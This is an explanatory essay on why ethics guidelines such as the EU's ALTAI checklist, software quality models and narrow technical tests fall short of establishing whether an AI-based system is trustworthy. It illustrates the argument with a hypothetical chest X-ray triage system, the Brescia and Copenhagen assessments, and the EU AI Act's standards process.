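# Why guidelines and narrow technical tests do not establish whether an AI-based system is trustworthy

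## What trustworthiness means and how conventional systems are shown to have it

Governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers share the goal of trustworthy AI, meaning AI-based systems that people have good reason to rely on. Much of the writing about it consists of guidelines that list broad aims. The European Union's guidelines, for example, name seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and fairness. Engineers measure much narrower properties, such as how often an image classifier errs or whether a slight change to an image alters the classifier's output. A hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic product needs to judge the whole product in its own wards, and both the guidelines and the measurements are far from sufficient for that.

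Engineers have had to make such judgements for decades about non-AI software in aircraft, railway signals and radiotherapy machines. Many proposals for assessing AI borrow their methods, so it helps to understand those methods and the assumptions behind them.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude a person holds, while trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever the person relies on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes this distinction, and *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophers and psychologists agree on it. They also agree that both trust and trustworthiness depend on the task. People seldom trust anyone completely. Trust usually takes the form "A trusts B to do X", so a patient may trust a doctor to read an X-ray but not to drive the ambulance.

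Studies of people and machines mostly treat trust as an attitude too. According to *In AI We Trust?* (2019), the most widely used definition describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose something. Other definitions treat trust as an intention or a behaviour. On any of these definitions, a questionnaire among doctors measures how much they trust a system, but doesn't show whether they are right to trust it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), warns that operators may over-trust or under-trust the output of an AI-based system. Both are mistakes only because how much reliance a system merits is separate from how much operators trust it.

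In the assessment of systems, trustworthiness is the degree to which a system merits reliance for a stated use, so both a nurse and a thermometer can be trustworthy. Some philosophers would object to applying the word to machines. On Annette Baier's influential account, trust differs from mere reliance because it can be betrayed, and a broken alarm clock disappoints its owner but does not betray them. Someone who accepts this may conclude that only the people behind a system can be trustworthy. That view is reasonable, but it makes little difference to how systems are assessed.

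*Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines the term as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Under this definition, a system that works well but that nobody can check is not trustworthy. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by an expert committee of the American National Research Council, similarly treats software as "guilty until proven innocent". The reference to expectations is harder to defend, because expectations can be too low or rest on advertising, and a hospital's managers, doctors and patients may well expect different things. Trustworthiness therefore needs to be judged for a stated use.

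### A hypothetical X-ray system

Suppose an emergency department takes chest X-rays of adults who arrive with a cough, fever or breathlessness. At night a single radiologist reads the images in order of arrival, and an image can wait for hours. The hospital installs a system that scores each image for signs of pneumonia, an infection of the lungs. When the score passes a threshold, the system flags the image, moves it to the front of the radiologist's worklist and shows the flag to the emergency physician. The system is meant to shorten the wait for patients with pneumonia. It does not diagnose anyone, and the radiologist still reads every image.

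Missed cases and false flags cause different harms. If the system misses a patient's pneumonia, that patient waits longer than before because flagged images are read first. A physician may also take the missing flag as reassurance, which the developer never intended. A false flag delays another patient, and if there are enough of them, the staff will stop looking at flags.

The learned component in this example is only the function that turns an image into a score. A developer set its behaviour by fitting numbers to data. The AI-based system also includes the software that fetches the image, the threshold, the worklist, the display, the physician, the radiologist and the hospital's procedure for cases where the two disagree. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) concentrates on the learned function but stresses that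 testing the conventional software around it matters just as much. People are part of the system too, so if it achieves its purpose only when physicians ignore a missing flag, an assessor also has to establish how likely they are to do so.

### How a learned component is made

The developer starts with examples, say 100,000 archived chest X-rays from three other hospitals. Each has a label $y$, which is 1 if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia and 0 if it did not. A computer stores each image as a grid of brightness values, $x$. The developer chooses a general form for the function $f_\theta(x)$, which turns this grid into a score between 0 and 1. The function is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. The parameters, $\theta$, are the adjustable numbers in the chain, and there may be millions of them. They start out random,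 so the first scores are meaningless.

The developer then picks a loss function, a formula for how far the scores lie from the labels. For yes-or-no labels a common choice is cross-entropy, averaged over all $n$ images:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,y_i \ln f_\theta(x_i) + (1-y_i)\ln\big(1-f_\theta(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

For an image labelled as pneumonia, a score of 0.9 contributes a loss of about 0.11 before averaging, and a score of 0.1 contributes about 2.30. A computer calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, shifts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The learned component is the function with its fitted parameters, produced without anyone writing down what pneumonia looks like.

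Nessler and colleagues point out that, for technical reasons, developers often optimise a different quantity from the one that matters in the application. In the X-ray case, the cross-entropy loss penalises a confident miss exactly as much as an equally confident false alarm, which no clinician would, and it does not account for waiting time. The labels are also a substitute, since they record what a radiologist wrote rather than what the patient had. Nessler and colleagues also explain that slight changes to the settings or the random starting values can produce a very different final function. They add that most of these functions perform about equally well overall. That does not show whether a function is right about a particular image, because it may get one input wrong even when it handles those around it correctly.

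A dose calculator, by contrast, might refuse any dose above a limit that a programmer typed in. A reviewer can find that line of code, ask which requirement it serves, and ask a pharmacist whether the number is right. A neural network has no such line. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a comparison of aviation certification with AI governance, says AI differs from conventional software here because the counterpart of source code is the training process and the fitted parameters, and no requirements document specifies either. For the X-ray component, this means there is no written reason why its score should be right. The article also objects that AI output varies from one run to the next. That is true of language models that pick their words partly at random, but it is a separate problem and hardly affects the X-ray component, which gives the same image the same score every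 time once its parameters are fixed.

### How conventional software earns confidence

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) attributes the reliability of traditional systems to formal verification, testing, fault tolerance and knowledge of their operating limits. All of these presuppose a written specification. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama et al., 2023) describes verification and validation as the process of gaining confidence that a system is correct relative to its requirements, so somebody has to state the intended behaviour before the process can begin.

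The National Research Council committee distinguishes requirements from specifications, which such documents often mix. Requirements are conditions that must hold in the world, such as that trains do not collide or that a patient does not receive an overdose. A specification describes the software's behaviour at its own boundary, meaning which signals it sends in response to which inputs. An argument for dependability must therefore show that the code meets the specification, which engineers can in principle check by machine. It must also show that software meeting the specification will satisfy the requirements, which depends on facts about the environment that only people who know the domain can confirm.

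An accident at Warsaw in September 1993 shows the gap between the two. An Airbus A320 landed in heavy wind. Its software kept reverse thrust off unless both the left and right landing gears were under compression, which was meant to indicate contact with the ground. The aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, overran the runway and hit an embankment, and a pilot died. The software had met its specification flawlessly. But the requirement was to keep reverse thrust off only in the air, and uncompressed landing gear turned out to be a poor stand-in for being in the air. (The official investigators blamed the crew for not aborting the landing, although they noted the software's deficiencies too.)

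Once there is a specification, programmers write code to meet it and colleagues review the code. Testers derive tests from individual requirements and state the expected results. For small critical parts, engineers may prove mathematically that the code satisfies its specification for every possible input. The committee considers this affordable for small to medium-sized critical systems but still insists on extensive testing of proven code, because a proof depends on assumptions about the hardware, the surroundings and the operators.

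Engineers also state how far each property can be relied on, and under what conditions. The committee gives the example of a railway signal. A wrong "stop" once in 10,000 hours might be tolerable because it only causes delay, while a wrong "go" might be tolerable only once in 100 million hours. Another example is a collision-avoidance system that may deserve full reliance when two aircraft approach each other at less than the speed of sound, but none outside those limits. At twice that speed its alerts would come too late, and with a third aircraft nearby its advice could create a new conflict.

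Aviation has perhaps the most elaborate version of this. Certification authorities in America and Europe use DO-178C, a guidance document for airborne software. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes its five levels, which run from A, for software whose failure would be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. The more serious the effect of a failure, the more checks are required. Developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. At level A they must also meet MC/DC, a demanding criterion for how thoroughly the tests exercise the logic.

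*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI statistically, states that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft traces back to a failure in software developed and certified under the standard. However, an accident like the one at Warsaw, where the software did what its specification demanded, would not count as a software failure. The same paper gives the target for a function such as flight control as at most one failure in a billion hours. That is about 114,000 years, so nobody has confirmed the target by watching one system run. The National Research Council committee accepts that avionics software has an excellent record but suspects that the industry's safety culture explains much of it. It calls claims of extraordinary dependability that rest only on following a prescribed process "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible".

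*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that developers have shown some learned components, including one that classifies runway signs, to be compatible with conventional aviation assurance up to level C, the middle of the scale. It reports that the standard methods do not suffice above that level.

### Quality models: lists of what to look for

People want more from software than correctness, and a quality model is a standard list of the other qualities they want. The best known is ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), usually cited by its number, 25010. *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) sets out its nine characteristics and their subcharacteristics in full. The 2023 edition was the first to include safety. The questions in the right-hand column apply the list to the X-ray system.

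| Characteristic | Some subcharacteristics | A question about the X-ray system |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | Completeness, correctness, appropriateness | How often does the flag match the radiologist's reading? |
| Performance efficiency | Time behaviour, capacity | Does the score arrive before the radiologist opens the image? |
| Compatibility | Co-existence, interoperability | Can it exchange files with the hospital's image archive? |
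| Interaction capability | Operability, user error protection | Can a physician tell "no flag" from "no analysis"? |
| Reliability | Availability, fault tolerance, recoverability | What happens to the worklist when the server stops? |
| Security | Confidentiality, integrity | Can an outsider read or alter the images? |
| Maintainability | Modularity, modifiability, testability | Can an engineer correct one kind of error without causing others? |
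| Flexibility | Adaptability, installability | Will it work with another hospital's X-ray machines? |
| Safety | Fail safe, hazard warning | Does an image keep its place in the queue if the analysis fails? |

At least half of these questions concern ordinary software and can be answered with ordinary methods. The learned component makes questions harder to answer mainly in the rows on functional suitability, maintainability and flexibility, and those difficulties also affect safety. The list also has gaps. It has no subcharacteristic for fairness, so an assessor using it would not be prompted to check whether the system misses pneumonia more often in women than in men. Chance and colleagues grouped the terms that researchers use for trustworthy autonomous systems into eight categories, one of them ethical. ISO/IEC also has a separate quality model for AI.

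A quality model only defines terms, however many qualities it lists. ISO/IEC defines functional correctness as the capability to provide accurate results when intended users use the product. The developer and the buyer still have to decide how accurate the results must be, which patients to measure accuracy on, and whether a faster response can make up for lower accuracy.

### Five assumptions

The conventional methods work to the extent that five things hold:

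1. Someone has written down the intended behaviour.
2. An assessor can recognise a correct result.
3. The internal structure of the software corresponds to its behaviour, so that reading or exercising a part of the code reveals something about what the software does.
4. The tested situations represent the real ones.
5. Evidence about the parts adds up to evidence about the whole.

Conventional software meets these conditions only imperfectly, and it would be unfair to hold AI to a standard that nothing else has reached. Written requirements are the weakest point. The National Research Council committee holds that only a tiny proportion of software failures come from bugs in the code, and that by far the largest class comes from mistakes in eliciting, recording and analysing requirements. This is expert judgement, not a count, because the committee found hardly any reliable data on failures,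 but the Warsaw case fits the pattern. Chance and colleagues say that most conventional processes presume requirements that are complete, precise and fixed before operation starts, but few large projects have such requirements.

A clerk can easily check a payroll program's result by redoing the sum. It is much harder to check the result of a program that simulates a new aircraft wing, because people run the simulation when they don't already know the answer. Instead, they test the program on simplified cases and compare its results with those of other programs. A radiologist can judge the X-ray system's output, but two radiologists may disagree.

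A change to one piece of conventional code can disturb pieces that nobody touched, so the committee wants engineers to re-examine the evidence after every modification. Still, the correspondence is good enough to support repairs. After the Warsaw accident, an engineer could name the faulty condition and say what should replace it. If the X-ray component misses a pneumonia, its developer can add similar images to the data and refit the parameters, but this produces a different function, whose other answers may also have changed.

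Engineers have always found it hard to make conventional tests represent real situations. A few load tests on a steel beam support conclusions about the loads in between, because physical behaviour is mostly continuous. Software behaviour is not guaranteed to be continuous, so a few tests don't support similar conclusions about untested cases. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was dependable there, but engineers later reused it on Ariane 5, where the assumptions about its surroundings no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically.

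The Ariane failure is also a reason not to judge a system by adding up evidence about its parts. The committee says that correct components can make a faulty system, and gives an example from car electronics in which operating a rear window set off the airbags if the radio was on and the brake pedal was down. Simulation exposed the fault before any cars had to be recalled. Engineers limit such faults by keeping critical functions small and isolated, so that the argument for each one involves few parts. This is only partly possible in the X-ray system. A developer can isolate the worklist software from the scoring function, but the score affects patients through a physician's reading of a flag, and no firewall separates the score from that reading.

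## Guidelines and checklists: from a principle to a verdict

Guidelines start with what people want from a whole system, including the physicians who use it and the hospital that runs it, and work down towards questions that somebody can answer. Their main advantage over a test of the learned component is this wider scope. But to reach a verdict on one product, an assessor has to get from a phrase like "respect for human autonomy" to a decision about installing it, and competent people can disagree at every step.

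### The European guidelines and their checklist

In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, AI HLEG for short. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. Under these guidelines a trustworthy system is lawful, ethical and robust. The ethical part rests on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out how and why a system reaches its results. From the principles the group derived seven requirements. Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, summarise them along these lines:

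1. Human agency and oversight: people keep their role in decisions, and the system respects their fundamental rights.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, withstands attacks and does as little harm as possible.
3. Privacy and data governance: the people running the system protect personal data and keep the data sound.
4. Transparency: people can understand a decision and trace it back to the data.
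5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system works without bias and includes the people it affects.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers consider effects on society, democracy and the environment.
7. Accountability: somebody answers for the outcomes, and people can raise concerns.

The group then turned the requirements into a questionnaire. More than 350 stakeholders took part in a trial of an early version, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. The final version, AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), came out that July. Most of its questions take a yes or no answer. AI HLEG recommends that a mixed team answer them, with developers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. An organisation may pick the questions that suit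 its system and add others. A web version gives recommendations in response to some answers. Only the user can see those recommendations and the results, according to AI HLEG's *How to complete ALTAI*.

### One question about the X-ray system

The principle of respect for human autonomy leads to the first requirement, human agency and oversight. One ALTAI question under this requirement is "Could the AI system affect human autonomy by generating over-reliance by end-users?" A follow-up question is about procedures to prevent such over-reliance.

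Suppose the radiologist and an emergency physician answer for the hospital. The radiologist says no, because she reads every image herself, flagged or not, and the score only changes the order. The physician says yes, because at three in the morning, with no report yet and no flag on the screen, he is inclined to let a patient with a cough wait.

Both describe the system correctly, but they differ over who the end-users are and how much reliance is too much. If 20 of every 100 patients have pneumonia, and the system flags 18 of them along with 8 of the 80 who don't have it, then 2 of the 74 unflagged patients have pneumonia. A missing flag therefore lowers the chance of pneumonia from 20% to about 3%, and a physician who disregarded it would be ignoring useful evidence. Whether the physician relies on it too much depends on how much harm a delay would do to those 2 patients and how much harm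 unnecessary treatment would do to the other 72, and ALTAI contains no figure for either.

They disagree again on the follow-up question. The developer has put a warning in the manual and trained the staff for an hour. The radiologist counts this as a procedure, but the physician wants to know whether anyone has checked that his colleagues behave differently afterwards. A third assessor might take the word "could" literally and answer yes to the first question for every system, since any flag could mislead somebody.

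Even if the team agrees on an answer, it still has no verdict, because ALTAI has no pass mark and no rule for weighing one answer against another. The hospital has to decide for itself what a "yes" means for the purchase.

### What a completed list leaves open

The assessor has to define many terms besides over-reliance. Zicari and colleagues object that the guidelines do not tie terms such as fairness and well-being to the system's field of use. For the X-ray system, fairness might mean missing the same share of pneumonias among women as among men, or raising false alarms equally often for both, and a system that satisfies one measure may fail the other. ALTAI also has a question on whether the training data are up to date, complete and of high quality. The developer's 100,000 images may be a complete record of three hospitals and still include no patients from the hospital buying the system.

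The checklist also lacks thresholds. One question is whether low accuracy could have damaging consequences. For the X-ray system the answer is obviously yes, but that doesn't establish how accurate the system is or needs to be. Another question is whether the developer has defined risk levels, which the developer is free to choose. A company content to catch 60% of pneumonias could answer yes as honestly as one that insists on 95%. No single threshold could suit chest X-rays, chatbots and recruitment software, so it would be unreasonable to blame the expert group for leaving it out. The threshold has to come from somewhere else, such as a medical standard or the hospital's own analysis of harm.

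Many of the questions are also about the organisation. All ten under "General Safety" begin with "Did you" and cover steps such as defining risks, planning for faults and assessing possible misuse. A diligent developer with a poor classifier could say yes to nearly all of them. It makes sense to ask about both the product and the people, but whether a product meets a requirement such as human oversight then depends on where it is used. The same X-ray software might meet that requirement in a hospital that trains its staff but not in one that doesn't.

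Sometimes two requirements conflict. *Assessing Trustworthy AI in Times of COVID-19* (Allahabadi, Amann and colleagues, 2022) examines a system that scores lung damage on chest X-rays at a public hospital in Brescia, Italy. The assessors could not verify how well its data represented ethnic groups because nobody had recorded the patients' ethnicity. Recording it would have allowed them to check fairness, but would also have created more sensitive data to protect. An assessor can fully answer the questions about both fairness and privacy and still not know which should take priority.

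Finally, the organisation that answers the questions often wants to sell or use the system. Even an honest team can overlook problems it would rather not find, and no outsider has to see the evidence behind its answers. AI HLEG acknowledges this limit and does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements.

### What agreement on words leaves undecided

Researchers have repeatedly counted the principles in AI guidelines and found a good deal of agreement. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) brings together ten such reviews. One of the best known, by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena (2019), examined 84 documents and found them converging on transparency, justice and fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility, and privacy. Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues (2023) covered 200 documents and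 identified 17 principles, and the most common were much the same as in the 2019 review.

The guidelines agree more on the names of principles than on their details. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found no principle that appeared in all 84 of the documents they read, though transparency appeared in 73. They also found substantial differences over what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to put them into practice, all of which an assessor needs to know. Transparency may mean in one guideline that a company should publish its data sources, and in another that a patient should receive an explanation of a particular score.

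Some of the convergence also comes from how reviewers group principles. Papademas and colleagues report that one review reduced 47 principles to five and another grouped 54 terms into eight. A third chose its four principles before it began, so their presence in its results is not a finding. Corrêa and colleagues put reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness into a single category. An engineer would test reliability and security differently, and the two can conflict. For example, a worklist server that shuts down at the first sign of an intruder is more secure but less available.

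The counts are still useful to people who draft laws or standards, because they show which topics will meet little resistance. But they don't help an assessor decide whether a system is trustworthy, and counting 200 documents instead of 84 doesn't change that.

### Mittelstadt's argument

The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt offered an explanation for this gap in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). The principles in AI guidelines resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The medical principles are just as vague, yet doctors can work with them. Mittelstadt attributes this to four features of medicine that AI development lacks.

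Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. Developers usually answer to an employer, whose interests may differ from those of the people the system affects. Medicine also has detailed norms of good conduct, developed over a long professional history, and established methods for getting from a principle to a decision, including ethics committees and the study of earlier cases. Doctors who behave badly can lose their licence or face a lawsuit. Without these supports, Mittelstadt argues, agreement on principles may hide deep political and moral disagreements that emerge only when someone has to make a decision.

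The argument applies most directly to products with no established profession around them, such as a chatbot that a company sells to the public. The X-ray system is a mixed case, because the radiologist and the physician have medical duties but the developer who chose the training labels and the threshold may not. More sanctions are also available now than in 2019, because the EU's AI Act has given several of the seven requirements legal counterparts. The comparison also makes medicine look somewhat better than it is, since doctors have done serious wrong despite licences and ethics committees.

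None of this refutes Mittelstadt's modest conclusion that principles are insufficient by themselves. He suggests additions such as licences for developers of high-risk systems and more attention to the ethics of organisations. The analogy with medicine cannot establish whether those additions would be enough.

### Guidelines as a prompt for discussion

Defenders of guidelines can reply that this criticism judges them by a purpose they never had, since they are meant to set aims and start discussion, and others can do the testing. ALTAI itself provides good support for this reply. AI HLEG calls it an "initial approach" to evaluation, hopes its questions will encourage "thoughtful reflection", and advises teams that get stuck to seek outside help.

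This reply is a little too convenient. The website for AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* describes the tool as helping to assess whether a system "complies" with the seven requirements. The European Commission calls it a checklist for developers who want to implement the requirements. A manager who reads these descriptions could understandably treat a completed list as a verdict on the system.

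ALTAI is useful as a prompt. Its question about over-reliance would make the developer of the X-ray system think about the emergency physician, whom a purely technical team might forget. Its fifth requirement raises bias, which the ISO/IEC quality model leaves out. When ALTAI is used as a prompt, the disagreement between the radiologist and the physician is also useful, because it reveals that the hospital has never decided what a missing flag means.

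If guidelines work as prompts, they should change what people notice or decide. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, covers matters such as honesty, privacy and avoiding harm. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories that each ended in an ethical decision. They explicitly told some participants to consider the code, compared their answers with those of a control group, and observed no effect.

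The result is discouraging but narrow. The participants read a general code once, alone, and made decisions about imaginary cases, whereas ALTAI is meant for a team that discusses its own product. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect. If the 168 participants had formed two equal groups and given yes-or-no answers, the study would have had about a three-in-four chance of missing a true difference of ten percentage points on one story.

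A later experiment with a more specific document had better results. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud as they used it. Eleven of them also received a datasheet, which describes where a dataset comes from and what it contains, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other twelve. With so few participants, this is only suggestive, and mentioning a problem is easier than giving up a profitable product because of it. Still, a datasheet contains facts about the data at hand, which a code of ethics does not, and prompts probably help more when they come with such facts.

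### Z-Inspection

Z-Inspection takes the idea of guidelines as a prompt for discussion further than any questionnaire. It is a procedure in which specialists from several fields use the EU guidelines to examine one system in the place where people use it. Zicari and colleagues, who began developing it in late 2018, describe steps that run roughly as follows:

1. The organisers check for conflicts of interest, assemble the team and agree on what the assessment will cover.
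2. The team and the people responsible for the system work out scenarios: who uses it, for what purpose, and what each person expects from it.
3. The specialists write down ethical, technical and legal problems in their own words.
4. They assign each problem to one or more of the EU principles and requirements, and merge their lists into one.
5. They look for evidence for the claims that people have made about the system.
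6. They make recommendations and, where necessary, arrange to monitor the system over time.

The third step clearly improves on a checklist, because a radiologist can raise a problem that no one writing a general questionnaire would have thought of.

The assessment in Brescia shows what the procedure can find. During the first wave of COVID-19, radiologists at the hospital divided each patient's lungs into six zones and scored each zone from 0 to 3. Engineers and radiologists then trained a set of neural networks to estimate these scores. The hospital installed the system experimentally in December 2020, and by mid-April 2021 it had processed more than 19,000 images, although radiologists looked at only a fraction of these through its special interface. Allahabadi and colleagues formed a team of over 50 experts and divided most of them into working groups by field. The groups wrote their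 reports independently and raised more than 50 issues, which a smaller team merged. That team identified five as the most important: unproven clinical benefit, doubts about the protection of patients' data, a lack of transparency, possible influence on the radiologists, and a small and unrepresentative dataset.

The fourth of these is ALTAI's question about over-reliance, applied to a real hospital. At first, radiologists could see the system's score only after they had saved their own report. They asked to see it earlier because that suited their work better, and the hospital agreed. From then on, the score could anchor their judgement, meaning they might settle on a number close to the one they had just seen. Five working groups raised this concern. Testing the neural networks would not have revealed it, because the change did not alter them.

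The developers were still studying how much the score influenced the radiologists. The three independent radiologists on the team thought the system supported their colleagues without disempowering them, but they worried about younger radiologists. The procedure helped the team identify the right question and the people to ask, but the answer still had to come from an experiment.

Other conclusions depended on judgement. The technical group was "not sure" that about 5,000 images were enough to train the system. In the merged list this became "likely not enough", and Allahabadi and colleagues cite no calculation for either version. They also set two different standards for clinical benefit. In one place, a radiologist with the system must outperform the system alone, and in another, a radiologist alone. If radiologists score 80% of images correctly, the system 90%, and the two together 85%,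 the combination meets the second standard but not the first.

Assigning issues to requirements was also subjective, as Allahabadi and colleagues acknowledge. Different groups put similar issues under different requirements and had to reach a consensus. Separate assessments also differed. The Brescia team placed the lack of proven benefit under technical robustness and safety, while Zicari and colleagues, assessing a Danish system, placed doubts about usefulness under societal and environmental well-being. These differences do no harm as long as the requirements serve as labels in a discussion. But if a hospital wanted a pass or fail for each requirement, the result would depend on who assigned the issues.

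The Danish system monitors emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a possible cardiac arrest. Dispatchers there had been missing about a quarter of the arrests that happened outside hospitals. In a study of 108,607 recorded calls, the system caught a larger share of arrests than the dispatchers did, and recognised them after a median of 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. It also raised more false alarms, with about 21% of its alerts correct, compared with 33% for the dispatchers. The developers then ran a randomised trial with 5,242 calls. The system again recognised more arrests than the dispatchers alone, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more than those who received none.

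Zicari and colleagues could not tell which of several explanations was right. The dispatchers may not have trusted the alerts, may have grown tired of false ones, or may have paid them too little attention. The team did identify a conflict of values. If the system really catches cardiac arrests that dispatchers miss, requiring dispatchers to follow every alert might save lives, but it would take the decision away from the person responsible for the call. It would also send more ambulances to people who don't need them, while others wait.

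Someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional cardiac arrest the system recognises. The developers deliberately favoured catching arrests over avoiding false alarms, but Zicari and colleagues found no justification for the balance they chose. The guidelines could not provide one, because the principle of preventing harm supports both sending an ambulance to a possible arrest and keeping it free for other emergencies.

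Neither assessment declared whether the system was trustworthy. Allahabadi and colleagues posed that question at the outset, but they describe Z-Inspection as a continuing way to bring out ethical issues, not as a means of reaching a "final answer". They also list gaps in their work, and probably the most serious is that no patient treated while the system was running took part. The assessments would give a hospital that wanted to buy the system a much better list of things to find out, including whether it improves care at all, but the hospital would still have to set its own standard for a satisfactory answer.

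## How laws and technical standards define a passing result

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is an attempt to set such a standard by law. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It turns much of the expert group's list into legal duties for the providers of these systems, the companies that put them on the market. In principle, a hospital could then rely on an official finding that a product had passed.

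### From a legal requirement to a certificate

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly contained only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission has described how this works, and for the AI Act the steps are roughly these:

1. The Commission asks two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards that cover particular articles of the Act.
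2. Experts in their joint committee, JTC 21, write the standards.
3. The Commission checks each finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. A provider that follows the standard gains a "presumption of conformity", so authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers.
5. In the conformity assessment, the provider or an outside organisation called a notified body checks the system against the law. If it passes, the provider may sell it.

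A provider may ignore the standards and show in some other way that its system complies, but it then loses the presumption.

The X-ray system would almost certainly be high-risk, because software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs assessment by a notified body under EU medical device law. Under the amended Act, the notified body that examines the device under medical law also checks it against the AI Act's requirements and assesses the provider's quality management, so the provider would not need a separate procedure for each law. The notified body can demand more tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's don't satisfy it.

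### The wording on data, accuracy and robustness

Article 10 of the Act covers data, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9, on risk management, includes a rule about testing.

| Subject | Wording of the Act | Is there a figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing (Article 9) | "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" | Yes, but the provider chooses it |
| Coverage of the data (Article 10) | "sufficiently representative" | No |
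| Quality of the data (Article 10) | "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" | No |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | "an appropriate level" | No |
| Instructions for use (Article 15) | "levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" | Yes, but the provider only has to declare it |
| Robustness (Article 15) | "as resilient as possible" | No |

Elsewhere, the Act sets numerical requirements that do not concern how well a system performs. Providers must keep a system's logs for at least six months and its technical documentation for ten years, and in most cases two people must confirm a match made by remote biometric identification.

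An "appropriate" level of accuracy depends on the system's purpose, so a notified body could reject a system that is as accurate as any on the market but still not accurate enough for patients. But "as resilient as possible" depends on what engineers can achieve. If every known method leaves an image classifier easy to disrupt, a provider could meet this requirement with a fragile classifier.

The duty to declare accuracy lets buyers compare systems, but the value of the comparison depends on the metric. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have pneumonia. A system that never flags anyone is right about the other 80, so it is 80% accurate. It is still useless, because its sensitivity, the share of pneumonia cases it flags, is zero. A notified body would surely notice if the provider declared only the accuracy figure. It would find it harder to object to a sensitivity figure that was honestly reported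 but measured on easy cases, such as patients with advanced pneumonia.

Article 10 raises a similar problem. Whether the developer's images from three hospitals are "sufficiently representative" of a fourth depends on the patients and X-ray machines there, and on which differences affect the score. The Act requires data to reflect the setting in which people will use the system, so the provider can't rely on the number of images alone. But no amount of data or degree of similarity between hospitals automatically counts as enough.

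Unrecorded ethnicity hampered the assessors in Brescia, and the law is now clearer on when such data may be used. The 2026 amendment to the Act, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), allows hospitals and other users of high-risk systems, as well as providers, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. They may do so only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The amendment gives hospitals a lawful way to check for unequal performance, but it does not set a figure for how large a difference between groups they may accept.

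### The position in December 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The National Law Review lists medical devices in the second group, so the later date applies to the X-ray system. The legislators cited late standards as one reason for the delay.

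CEN and CENELEC missed an April 2025 deadline for standards supporting the EU's AI Act, and then missed an extended one. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the two bodies asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A year later, the Official Journal listed only one harmonised standard for the Act and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026).

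EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems, supports Article 17 of the EU AI Act and covers governance, control over a system's life cycle, and documentation. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard gives providers a clearer way to show that they are well organised, but it sets no level of accuracy for any product.

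JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The published ones include a report on data governance and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, neither of which gives a presumption of conformity.

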